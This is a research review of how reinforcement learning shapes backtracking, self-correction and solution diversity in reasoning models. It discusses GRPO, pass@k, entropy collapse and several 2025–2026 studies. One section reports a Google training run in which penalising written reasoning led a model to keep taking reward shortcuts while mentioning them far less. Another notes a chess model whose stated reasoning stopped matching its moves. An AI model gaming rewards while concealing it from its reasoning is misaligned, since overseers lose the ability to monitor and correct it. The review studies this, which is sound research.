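An explicit length penalty changes the reward itself. Suppose the penalty is 0.001 per token and the reward for a correct answer is 1. If going back to try again takes 200 more tokens, it adds 0.2 to the penalty, so it raises the expected reward only when it has more than a 20% chance of leading to the answer. The penalty discourages aimless revision, but it also teaches a model to give up on hard problems where backtracking seldom works. In Wei and Kim's proof, the length penalty could only speed up the search, because no rollout could stop before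 reaching the target.

GRPO can turn a small length penalty into a strong incentive to quit early. Suppose all eight attempts fail, four after 100 tokens with a reward of −0.1 and four after 600 tokens with a reward of −0.6. GRPO converts these rewards into advantages of +1 and −1. The shorter failures then get the same advantage as a correct answer in a group where half the attempts succeed. Applying the penalty only to correct attempts avoids this, since all eight failures then get the same reward.

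### Strong chess moves with unrelated reasoning

A final reward can also improve a model's choices while the reasoning before them gets worse. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, found this in chess, where a conventional chess program can score a move independently of the reasoning.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, on different kinds of chess data. In one dataset, most examples showed a board followed immediately by the best move. In another, most examples showed a sequence of four to six good moves, counting both players' moves, and then an estimate of how much the position's value would change. Both datasets also included smaller amounts of other chess data, some with written reasoning.

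The researchers then trained both models with reinforcement learning, using Dr. GRPO with eight rollouts per problem. Dr. GRPO does not divide the loss by response length, so that division cannot explain the results. The models wrote their reasoning before each answer, and the reward depended on the answer. A larger language model, gpt-oss-120b, rated the reasoning from 1 to 10 for effectiveness, efficiency and consistency with the chosen move. "Reasoning quality" in the table is the average of these three ratings.

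| | Best moves, before RL | Best moves, after RL | Move sequences, before RL | Move sequences, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are legal moves | 55% | 98% | 52% | 93% |
| Average rank of legal answers (1 = best move, 0 = worst) | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Picks the best of five given moves | 29% | 60% | 28% | 57% |
| Moves mentioned in the reasoning that are legal | 48% | 83% | 48% | 88% |
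| Reasoning quality | 5.0 | 2.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

Both models became much stronger, and the one trained on best moves was slightly ahead on most measures. But its reasoning often stopped matching its choice. In one example, it considers moving the king to f2, writes in general terms about activating the rooks, and then answers with a move from b2 to b3 that appears nowhere in the trace. The judge gave this response 1 out of 10 for consistency.

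Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that this model had become good at choosing moves internally but was still poor at reasoning about them in words. It may have been writing a justification for a move it had already chosen. The way GRPO assigns credit would allow this. If the move does not depend on the text before it, relevant reasoning is as common in correct attempts as in failed ones, so on average the updates do not favour it over irrelevant reasoning. The model trained on sequences had practised predicting what follows a move and how good the result is, which may have made its written analysis more useful for choosing moves.

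But training on move sequences did not always preserve reasoning quality. In smaller runs with a quarter as much fine-tuning data, reasoning quality fell from 4.2 to 2.4 for a model trained mainly on sequences, and from 4.7 to 3.1 for one trained on more varied data. In the larger runs, a model trained on best moves and then on sequences played best of all, with an average rank of 0.83, and its reasoning quality fell only from 5.1 to 4.8. It had twice as much fine-tuning data as either of the other two large models.

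The judge's ratings are also imprecise. Two of the researchers graded samples without knowing which model had written them, and their consistency ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.68 and 0.43. This agreement is adequate for detecting a drop as large as 5.0 to 2.2, but less so for judging individual traces. The ratings compare the model's written reasoning with the move it played, so they do not show whether changing the reasoning would have changed the move.

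Another dataset consisted of tree searches written out by a program, which described candidate moves, the replies to them and the branches it rejected. After reinforcement learning, a model fine-tuned on these searches chose moves with an average rank of 0.53, compared with 0.71 for a model fine-tuned on the same amount of best-move data. The search-trained model's reasoning quality fell from 4.4 to 2.3. Most of the text in the searches was stock phrasing. A small model trained on it learned to predict 71% of the tokens with near certainty, but the moves and evaluations remained hard to predict. A model can therefore learn the wording of a search without learning much about which branches to choose.

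### When a penalty reaches the written reasoning

One possible remedy is to score the reasoning as well as the answer, but this can change what a model writes without changing what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, so the case does not concern backtracking.

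In a small run that was not part of any released model, Google applied a penalty that took the model's reasoning into account, according to a passage from its safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Google gives this effect as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. A penalty on visible mistakes and reversals could similarly teach a model to stop writing about them while it continued to make them.

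## Whether a written change of course changes the answer

A model that writes "wait" may have found a mistake, or it may be about to repeat a correct calculation. How useful the word is depends on whether it marks a real revision, whether the revision changes the answer, and whether it comes at the right time.

### What a count of phrases measures

Many counts of backtracking start from a list of phrases. *The Value Axis* (2026) classes an attempt at an AIME problem as backtracking if it contains "Wait", "Actually", "Hmm" or any of ten other phrases at least once. By this rule, 1,584 of 4,550 attempts backtracked. An attempt containing "Actually, this is easy" counts the same as one in which the model gives up its whole approach. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) uses a longer list, which includes "instead" and "rather than". The paper calls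 the result a surface measure, suitable for comparing conditions but not for counting real revisions.

Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, sorted uses of "wait" by whether they came before or after the model reached its answer. They cut traces off at many points, asked the model to answer from there, and recorded the probability it gave to the correct answer. In successful traces, this probability usually jumped. They called a "wait" before the jump a "rethink", because it could be part of finding the answer, and a "wait" after the jump a "recall", because the model was checking a result it had already reached.

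The researchers compared two models built on the same 32-billion-parameter pretrained model. R1-32B was trained on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek prepared, and s1.1-32B on about 1,000. s1.1-32B wrote about 1.5 times as many rethinks, but a rethink in R1-32B was about four times as likely to precede a rise of more than 80 percentage points in the probability of the correct answer. A model can therefore learn to write rethinks from relatively few examples without learning to use them as effectively.

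Annotating each chunk of reasoning gives a better count of backtracking than matching phrases. *Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features* (2026) annotated chunks automatically and found backtracking in only 3–10% of them, often close together. The model's internal activations predicted backtracking in the next step better than features of the text did.

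### What models do after a first answer

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tracked answers instead of phrases. A language model read each trace line by line and marked every line that gave an answer to the problem or left only a trivial step to reach one. A separate program then checked whether each candidate answer was correct. People reviewed 426 candidates from 100 traces and judged that 94% had been extracted correctly.

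The researchers defined reflection as the text between one candidate answer and the next. If a trace gives 12, then 12 again, then 15, and 15 is correct, the first reflection is confirmatory and the second is corrective. They studied eight reasoning models from 2025 on five sets of mathematics problems. More than 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and for most models fewer than 2% were corrective. The text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

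The low share of corrections partly reflects how often the first answer was right. If a model solves a problem at once and then confirms the answer five times, it adds five reflections that had no error to correct. Cutting reflection off measures its value better than counting corrections does. In one test, a small detector ended Qwen3-8B's reasoning as soon as the detector found a candidate answer. This saved 29.9% of the tokens but lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%, so the model gave about a quarter more wrong answers. On MATH-500, the easiest set, wrong answers rose from 2.6% to 5.6%.

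A second version predicted from the question whether reflection was likely to help, and if so, let the model continue to its third candidate answer. This used 24.5% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. Some of the accuracy loss in both versions may have occurred because the detector stopped at a line that wasn't an answer.

Kang, Deng and colleagues also examined two models before and after reinforcement learning. The accuracy of the first answer rose by 7.7 points in one and 4.6 in the other, while the gain from later reflection rose by only 0.1 and 0.3. Similarly, models fine-tuned on traces with six candidate answers scored 4.05 points higher on average than models fine-tuned on traces with one, and 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. Including more examples of successful correction in the training data did not make the models better at correcting themselves.

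These measurements begin at the first candidate answer, so they miss any backtracking before it. A Countdown solver that tries 2 × 5, reaches 13 and 7, goes back and finds 10 has proposed only one answer, so its backtracking would count towards getting the first answer right. Better first answers after reinforcement learning could therefore come partly from better backtracking.

*BODHI* (2026) gives some reason to think so. It placed models at 2,500 dead ends from which they could reach the goal only by reversing their last move. A version of Qwen3-8B trained with RLVR gave that move an average probability of 15.4%, compared with 0.7% for a version distilled from another model's output. For SmolLM3-3B, the figures were 16.9% and 6.5%. Even after reinforcement learning, both models usually failed to make the necessary move.

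### Why a correlation cannot settle the matter

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that traces with a change of approach partway through were generally less accurate than traces without one. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, found the opposite in Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that reasons without writing. Huginn passes its activations through the same four layers repeatedly before it answers. Its final layers can turn the activations into an answer after any pass, so the researchers could track its top answer through 30 passes.

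Cui and Ye gave the model 260 multiple-choice questions with four options each. For example, when asked how biologists classify starfish, the model first settled on fish and then switched to echinoderm. They counted a backtrack when one option led for at least three passes in a row, and then another option led for at least three in a row and became the final answer. The model backtracked in 32% of cases, and its accuracy in those cases was 34% higher than in the rest.

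The model switched to the correct answer in 52% of its backtracks and ended on a wrong one in the rest. If the 34% difference between cases with and without backtracking is relative, the cases without it were right about 39% of the time. The switches were not random, since 72% of the abandoned answers were the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. But the paper's breakdown of abandoned answers lists only wrong options, so it doesn't show how often the model left a correct answer, the only kind of switch that could make its result worse.

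Neither correlation shows how backtracking affects accuracy, because the problems on which a model backtracks differ from those on which it does not. In the following invented example, backtracking improves accuracy on both easy and hard problems.

| | Correct with backtracking | Correct without backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 95 of 100 (95%) | 810 of 900 (90%) |
| Hard problems | 240 of 800 (30%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
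| All problems | 335 of 900 (37%) | 850 of 1,100 (77%) |

Over all problems, attempts with backtracking are right only about half as often, because most of them are at hard problems. Failure can also cause backtracking, since a model keeps trying until it finds a convincing answer. The comparison can also be biased in favour of backtracking, if a model mainly revises its answer when it knows enough to recognise the mistake.

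An experiment avoids these problems by changing how much a model backtracks on the same tasks. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) did this with spatial puzzles that models solved one move at a time, with and without permission to go back. When allowed to go back, some weaker models gained 1.1 to 2.7 percentage points in accuracy, while stronger ones lost 1.8 to 5.8. Going back got GPT-OSS 120B, one of the stronger models, out of dead ends, so it finished 94% of the puzzles instead of 85%, but it solved fewer of them correctly.

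### Removing the internal signal

*Backtracking is Decorative* (2026) reports that a change of course is determined inside the model before it writes "Wait" or "Actually", and identifies an internal signal that drives the change. Removing this signal roughly halved backtracking without changing accuracy, across several model families and on both mathematical and other reasoning. In one model examined in detail, three of the four parts of the mechanism were present before reinforcement learning, which fits Ward and colleagues' evidence about where backtracking comes from.

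This is stronger evidence than a correlation, and it agrees with the finding that most reflection confirms an answer. If most backtracks change nothing, a model can lose many of them without doing worse. But half of the backtracking remained, and that half might include most of the useful corrections. A model may need the signal to produce a habitual "wait" but not to backtrack when it meets a plain contradiction.

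A small loss would also be hard to detect. If reflection adds 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, as Kang, Deng and colleagues measured, then removing a random half of it should lower the score by only 0.7 to 1.75 points. A score near 80% on 500 problems, with one attempt at each, has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. The average could also stay the same because the model lost both helpful and harmful revisions, and their effects cancelled out.

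The model might also still correct itself without the signal. It could recalculate a result without saying so, or reject the wrong option before writing anything, as Huginn does. An unchanged score would then show that the model doesn't need the written signal, though it may still need to revise.

### Banning the word "wait"

In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) made it almost impossible for models to write any of 17 words, including "wait", "alternatively", "but", "check" and "again". QwQ-32B's traces became 16–31% shorter on three mathematics competitions. Its accuracy rose from 91.3% to 95.5% on one, fell from 73.3% to 71.3% on another, and rose from 66.7% to 68.0% on AIME 2025, a gain of two correct attempts out of 150.

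The ban did not stop the models from revising. In one published trace, Qwen3-32B still discarded a false solution to an equation and checked the remaining one. Without the ban, it had worked through essentially the same algebra five times. The experiment therefore shows that the words are often unnecessary, but it gives less evidence about whether checking is unnecessary.

Smaller Qwen3 models, trained to reason by distillation, lost more than 5 percentage points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. The researchers suggest that models trained to copy reasoning depend more on its usual wording. But the comparison doesn't isolate the training method, because the distilled models had 4 to 14 billion parameters and the model trained with reinforcement learning had 32 billion.

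Hwang and colleagues got a different result when they suppressed words that were more common in wrong attempts. Average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 81.0% to 77.3% for R1-32B and from 74.7% to 70.1% for QwQ-32B. For s1.1-32B, the model trained on about 1,000 examples, average accuracy rose slightly, from 70.2% to 71.2%.

The two experiments disagree about QwQ-32B, but they banned different words. For that model, Hwang and colleagues banned "this", "if", "in", "the" and "alternatively", but not "wait". Banning such common words could lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to backtracking. Their list for R1-32B did include "wait", along with "if" and "in". The drop in that model's accuracy is consistent with the losses in the smaller distilled models, though it can't be attributed to banning "wait" alone.

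### Changing what the trace says

The best evidence that written checks can affect the answer comes from editing them. *How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems* (2026) studied two open OpenAI models, gpt-oss 20b and 120b, on a task adapted from the Tower of Hanoi. In that puzzle, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Both models solved about 95% of the problems.

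The researchers edited passages where a model checked its own work, either correcting a wrong check or corrupting a right one, and then let the model continue. Both kinds of edit affected the accuracy of the final solution. This shows that the models used the results of their checks and were not just commenting on an answer they had already chosen. But checking is only one part of backtracking. The experiment doesn't show how often a spontaneous change of course helps, and a model can follow a false statement in its trace even if it could have solved the problem without the true one.

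In *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026), such edits had a less consistent effect. The team had gpt-oss-20b add pairs of three-digit numbers in steps, then changed a digit in one step. For example, if the trace had reached 511 and was about to add 30, they changed 511 to 611 and checked whether the model wrote 641 or 541, the correct sum before the edit. On average, the model followed the altered number 39.3% of the time.

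When the model could continue freely, it openly corrected the error in 73% of the 60 hand-labelled traces. In another 23%, it reached the right sum even though its written steps did not support it. This mixture is not surprising, because addition is easy enough for the model to do partly without its trace.

The team then changed the model's activations at different layers instead of the text. The model followed the altered number much more often when the change was made in the middle layers than in the early ones. The team argues that the model detects an early change and switches to another way of finding the answer. Removing a backtracking signal could cause a similar switch, and the result would then describe the altered model better than the original.

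### Leaving a promising line too early

A real revision can still be a mistake if the model abandons an approach that would have worked. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this underthinking in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. In their main example, a problem involving two ellipses, QwQ-32B-Preview found a workable approach within 411 tokens. It then dropped that approach, wrote another 7,270 tokens over 24 further lines of thought, and finally guessed.

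The researchers measured how common this was by dividing wrong attempts into separate lines of thought. They gave two other models each line and the correct answer, and asked whether the line could lead to that answer. They counted a line as promising if either model was fully confident that it could. More than 70% of wrong attempts contained at least one promising line.

That figure is less reliable than it seems, because the judges wrongly accepted 18.2% of incorrect lines in a test of the method. If their errors were independent, an attempt consisting of six incorrect lines would still have a 70% chance of appearing to contain a promising one. Many attempts had more than six lines. QwQ-32B-Preview used words that signal a switch an average of 16 times per AIME 2024 attempt.

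The researchers' experiment is more convincing. They divided the odds of words such as "alternatively" by about 20 for the first 600 tokens of each line of thought. The models could still change course after that. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 38.3% to 44.1% for QwQ-32B-Preview, from 61.4% to 64.1% for a distilled 32-billion-parameter model, and from 73.8% to 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. Telling DeepSeek-R1 to finish every idea did not help.

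These models date from late 2024 and January 2025, and the gain was smallest for the strongest of them. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, although each model attempted every problem 32 times. *SmartSwitch* (2025) again found that premature switching was more common in wrong answers and on harder problems, but difficulty could explain the correlation between switching and wrong answers.

### Backtracking that clusters near the end

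Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, studied where backtracks fall within the whole trace. They collected 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of 60 AIME problems. The same model, with thinking switched off, labelled every line and scored how strongly that line reversed earlier reasoning. The researchers grouped backtracks into a cluster when each began within 500 words of the one before.

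Nearly all traces contained at least one moderate backtrack, including 93–96% of the correct ones on AIME 2024. The first usually came about 2,000 words into correct traces and about 3,000 words into wrong ones, so an early backtrack was not a sign of failure. This is consistent with the evidence on underthinking, because a model can fix a calculation early in its trace and keep the same approach.

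The larger difference came in the last twentieth of each trace, where 4–5% of lines in correct attempts were moderate backtracks, compared with 21–25% in wrong attempts. Wrong attempts also had more clusters of two or more backtracks, about 4.7 compared with about 1.8 in correct ones. In one wrong attempt, the model wrote that an equation had no solution, noted that this contradicted a theorem, and reversed itself in four consecutive lines. Other models and question sets showed the same pattern, though it was weaker on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

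The clusters gave little early warning of wrong answers. After 2,000 words, a filter based on them rejected 21.7% of the AIME 2024 traces, but the traces it kept were 73.5% accurate, against 73.2% with no filter. On AIME 2025 it rejected 27.0% and accuracy stayed at 64.5%. The paper compares this with keeping only the traces that finish within 2,000 words, which were 10.0% accurate on AIME 2024 and 6.7% on AIME 2025. For finished traces, a limit of 10,000 words did at least as well as a cluster-based filter and rejected fewer traces.

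Late clusters of reversals may therefore be a symptom of failure more than a cause. Some could be loops through states the model had already tried. Hard problems also produce a disproportionate share of wrong attempts, and a model that has found a convincing answer stops before it has reason to reverse itself repeatedly. To test whether the clusters do harm, researchers would have to redirect some attempts when a cluster begins and compare the results with those of attempts left to continue.

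## How reinforcement learning narrows the set of approaches a model tries

A model gains little from returning to a fork if it then takes the same branch again. If it picks the failed branch 50% of the time, it has an 87.5% chance of trying another branch within three returns. If it picks the failed branch 95% of the time, that chance is only 14%. The models that looped between Wikipedia pages went back to pages even after noting that they had already seen them, although a record of the failure in the trace should make a repeat less likely. Backtracking therefore depends, as independent attempts do, on how a model spreads its probability over the available branches, and reinforcement learning usually narrows that spread.

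### Why common solutions crowd out rare ones

Suppose a model must make 10 from 2, 3 and 5. It succeeds by starting with 2 + 3 in 6% of its attempts and by starting with 3 + 5 in 2%, and it fails in the other 92%. Both solutions earn the same reward, but training strengthens the first three times as much because the model samples it three times as often.

The effect compounds. If these three outcomes are the model's only options, the plain policy gradient raises the log-score of each successful option by an amount proportional to

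its probability × (1 − overall success rate).

That is 0.06 × 0.92 = 0.055 for 2 + 3 and 0.02 × 0.92 = 0.018 for 3 + 5. Following these updates until the success rate reaches 90% leaves 2 + 3 at 86% and 3 + 5 at 4%. Training never penalized 3 + 5, and its probability doubled, but its share of the correct attempts fell from a quarter to about a twentieth. Sampling adds to the problem, because a solution with a probability of 2% is missing from 85% of groups of eight rollouts. A language model also uses the same parameters for every problem, so a preference it learned on one puzzle can lead it into a dead end on another.

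Researchers usually track this concentration with entropy, the average of −log p over the model's choices. Entropy is zero when the model always makes the same choice and highest when all choices are equally likely. Among the correct attempts in the example, it falls from 0.81 bits to 0.27. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), from NVIDIA, reports that entropy can collapse early in training. The model then learns little from GRPO, because the attempts being compared are so alike. Raising the temperature, which makes the model pick unlikely tokens more often, only delayed the collapse.

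*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites a formula that relates performance R to entropy H as R = b − a × e^H, where a and b are constants. In this formula, performance rises as entropy falls, up to a maximum of b − a at zero entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the relationship depends heavily on the task, and traces entropy collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages, as in the example above. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that low entropy throughout training leads to worse results, while a drop confined to the last steps does little harm. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) warns that too much entropy obscures the learning signal with noise.

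### When more attempts favour the untrained model

Concentrating on fewer approaches can raise a model's average score while reducing the number of problems it can solve. For example, suppose a model has a 5% success rate on every problem before training. If training raises that rate to 50% on half the problems and lowers it to 0% on the other half, the average rises to 25%.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Pass@k before training | Pass@k after training |
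|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 25% |
| 4 | 19% | 47% |
| 16 | 56% | 50% |
| 64 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model succeeds five times as often with one attempt, but the untrained model overtakes it at 14 attempts. But a success rate measured as zero may only be very low. A model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time has a pass@64 of 6% and a pass@1024 of 64% on that problem, so a fall in pass@64 does not prove that the model has lost the solution entirely.

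Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossover in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with RLVR did better with one attempt, but the base models they started from overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The solution-only Countdown model that Qin and colleagues trained showed the same trade-off.

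When Yue and colleagues looked at individual problems in Minerva, they found that training increased both the number with success rates near 100% and the number with a success rate of zero. On AIME 2024, the untrained model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. It also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though the team tested this on only two problems. They concluded that RLVR makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it already had, but doesn't add new ones. But a model distilled from a stronger reasoning model beat its starting model at every k.

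Low entropy explains only part of the drop in pass@k. When the researchers raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the untrained model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the untrained model's, probably because a higher temperature makes all unlikely tokens more common, including unhelpful ones.

### Whether longer training adds new solutions

One reply is that these models had not trained for long enough. In its ProRL project (2025), NVIDIA argued that many more training steps could extend the range of problems a model can solve. But ProRL's gains shrank after thousands of steps, and performance then stalled or declined, according to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*.

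*Scaling Up RL* describes such a long run, in which NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following for about 16,000 GPU hours. To limit the loss of entropy, the team kept GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference model and periodically replaced that reference with a more recent copy of the model being trained. Average accuracy rose by 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These are single-attempt scores, so they do not show whether the starting model could have solved the same problems with hundreds of attempts.

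The artificial-language experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues is better evidence that reinforcement learning can add solutions. The trained model solved problems at levels where the pretrained model had failed in every attempt. This shows that it is possible in a setting where solutions needed new shortcuts and pretraining had prepared the model to build them, but not how often it happens in ordinary mathematics training.

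### Counting only answers with sound reasoning

Another objection is that pass@k counts lucky guesses. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Wen, Liu and colleagues therefore introduced CoT-Pass@K in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). This metric counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with an RLVR-trained version and used an 8-billion-parameter model to check each trace several times.

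By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The models differed little on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that Minerva's physics problems and free-form answers were too unlike the training problems, which were all mathematics with whole-number answers.

Guessing can't explain the whole dispute, though. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests and guessing is nearly impossible. They also read the correct attempts at the hardest AIME 2024 problems. With one unclear case excluded, the untrained model produced valid reasoning for five of the six problems it solved, compared with four of six for the trained model. Part of the disagreement may come from how strictly reasoning is graded. Wen and colleagues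 require it to be complete as well as accurate, so an untrained model that skips steps would lose credit even when its approach works.

### Too much training on problems already solved

A 2026 argument accepts that pass@k falls but disputes what the fall means. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, start from how much a problem's pass@k rises when its success rate p rises slightly, which is

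k × (1 − p)^(k−1).

The derivative of pass@256 with respect to a problem's success rate p is 256 when p is zero, but about 4 × 10⁻¹³ when p is 1/8. One success in eight rollouts therefore suggests that further training on the problem will add almost nothing to pass@256. The true success rate could be well below 1/8, but even allowing for this, the researchers calculate that 97% of the possible benefit lies in problems with no successes. Standard training makes most of its updates on problems with at least one success, where it continues to concentrate the model's probability on fewer approaches.

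One study trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning on about 7,500 mathematics problems for 20 passes. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average pass@1 (the success rate on a single attempt) on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number.

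Chance could produce some of these changes. For example, a problem with a 0.2% success rate yields no correct answer in 256 attempts about 60% of the time. The researchers got stronger evidence by changing which problems they trained the model on. When they updated it only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. Updating only on problems with more successes could lower pass@256. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, so eight failures give no training signal. This method skips the subtraction and gives each failure a reward of −1. The sampled mistakes become less likely, so other continuations gain probability, including any that lead to a solution.

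This weakens the inference that Yue and colleagues drew from falling pass@k, since a model can gain some solutions while losing more. The loss still matters, because someone who samples 256 attempts from the trained model solves fewer problems than they would with the model before training.

### Narrowing that pass@k cannot detect

Pass@k depends only on how often a model succeeds, so it doesn't measure how many different solutions the model finds. In the Countdown example above, the success rate rose from 8% to 90%, which raised pass@k at every k, even though one solution came to dominate.

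Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, found this narrowing in trained models. They chose 469 mathematics problems with at least three distinct solution methods and had GPT-5.2 group correct solutions by method, which it did in agreement with human labels on 85% of pairs. After GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B's pass@32 rose from 66.5% to 71.7%, but the average number of methods in 16 correct solutions fell from 1.96 to 1.76. For the 3-billion-parameter version, pass@32 rose from 60.3% to 64.4%, while the average fell from 2.30 to 1.79.

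*What pass@k Cannot Measure* (Rath, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model on its own shortest correct solutions. Both methods gave a pass@32 of about 97% on grade-school problems, but the GRPO model's correct solutions had about 15% less variety in their three-word sequences than the fine-tuned model's. This measure reflects differences in wording more than differences in how the problems were solved. Rath and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which GRPO increased token entropy in two distilled models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so whether GRPO reduces or increases variety may depend on the starting model and the difficulty of the problems.

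### Less variety but better backtracking

*BODHI* examined variety and backtracking in the same models. The researchers collected about 20,000 correct solutions to 235 AIME problems and split them into segments. To distinguish new steps from rewordings of the same step, they used a language model to merge segments with the same mathematical meaning, which produced a tree for each problem. Segments within a node differ only in wording or detail, and each branch represents a different continuation.

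The team then measured how strongly each model preferred one of two continuations of the same text. When the continuations differed in meaning, RLVR models had stronger preferences than distilled models in all four model families. Their preferences were also stronger when the continuations were two wordings of the same step, though in one family this difference was not statistically significant. The narrowing therefore affected the content of the reasoning as well as its style.

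Because those tests used prepared continuations, the researchers also had two models write their own continuations, 128 from each of 200 starting points. After RLVR, Qwen3-8B produced on average 2.3 fewer distinct continuations per starting point, and Gemma 3 12B produced 8.0 fewer. The share of the most common continuation rose by 3 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and 7 in Gemma.

Maze tests showed more clearly what the models had gained and lost. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on correct paths, then applied RLVR, and tested both versions on 500 mazes. They also tested both versions with software that blocked certain moves.

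| Moves the software blocks | Mazes solved before RLVR | Mazes solved after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 13.0% |
| Moves into walls | 62.6% | 39.2% |
| One move on the shortest path | 3.8% | 4.6% |

The earlier version failed mostly because it walked into walls. When the software prevented that, the earlier version solved far more mazes than the RLVR version, whose legal moves were less varied. Blocking a move on the shortest path also reduced the RLVR version's successes more, by about 65% compared with 50% for the earlier version.

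At the maze dead ends described earlier, RLVR raised Qwen3-8B's average probability of turning back from 0.007 to 0.154, but the improvement was uneven. The probability was still zero at 1,824 of about 2,500 dead ends, down from 2,422, and averaged a little over one half at the rest.

The researchers also inserted an irrelevant step from another problem into partial solutions to mathematics problems. In all four families, models still reached the correct answer more often after RLVR than before. The share of problems solved rose from 7.7% to 13.2% for Qwen3-8B and from 52.7% to 81.8% for Qwen2.5-32B. Higher accuracy in general explains some of this gain, but probably not all of it. Without the irrelevant step, Gemma's accuracy rose only slightly after RLVR, from 23.6% to 26.4%, but the share of those correctly solved problems that it still solved with the step inserted rose from 38% to about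 half.

### How both changes can happen at once

At a dead end in one of these mazes, only one move can help, so concentrating probability on that move improves backtracking and lowers entropy. A corridor also has only one sensible way forward, and *BODHI* found that entropy fell there too. At a fork with several good branches, however, concentrating probability on one makes the model less likely to try the others.

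Narrowing does more harm when a model turns back more often, because recovering from a mistake requires both turning back and then choosing a different branch. In Qwen3-8B, RLVR raised the probability of turning back from 0.7% to 15.4%. Suppose it also lowered the probability of then choosing a different branch from 50% to 20%. The chance of doing both would still rise, from 0.35% to about 3%. But if the model already turned back every time, the same narrowing would lower that chance from 50% to 20%.

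*BODHI* offers a similar explanation for the effect on pass@k. It suggests that a single attempt succeeds more often because the model makes fewer invalid steps and recovers better, while extra attempts help less because they resemble each other. This is a conjecture, and the paper's main comparisons show what RLVR adds to a model that has already learned from examples, not to a newly pretrained one.

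### Training methods that preserve variety

Yuan and colleagues developed a method called Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG) from their overtraining argument. It weights each problem according to how many of its eight rollouts succeed. With their settings, the weight is 6.0 for no successes, 2.1 for one, 0.7 for two and 0.2 for three. Problems with four or more successes do not change the model. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

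| | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.5 | 96.2 | 7.4 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 77.5 | 93.0 | 10.8 | 46.7 |
| BBG | 75.6 | 96.6 | 9.9 | 63.3 |

BBG keeps most of the improvement in single attempts and avoids the loss at 256 attempts. Its pass@1 is 1 to 2.5 percentage points lower than GRPO's on these two benchmarks and on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. The model must also generate rollouts for problems that the method then discards. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so BBG's lead over GRPO there at 256 attempts is five problems.

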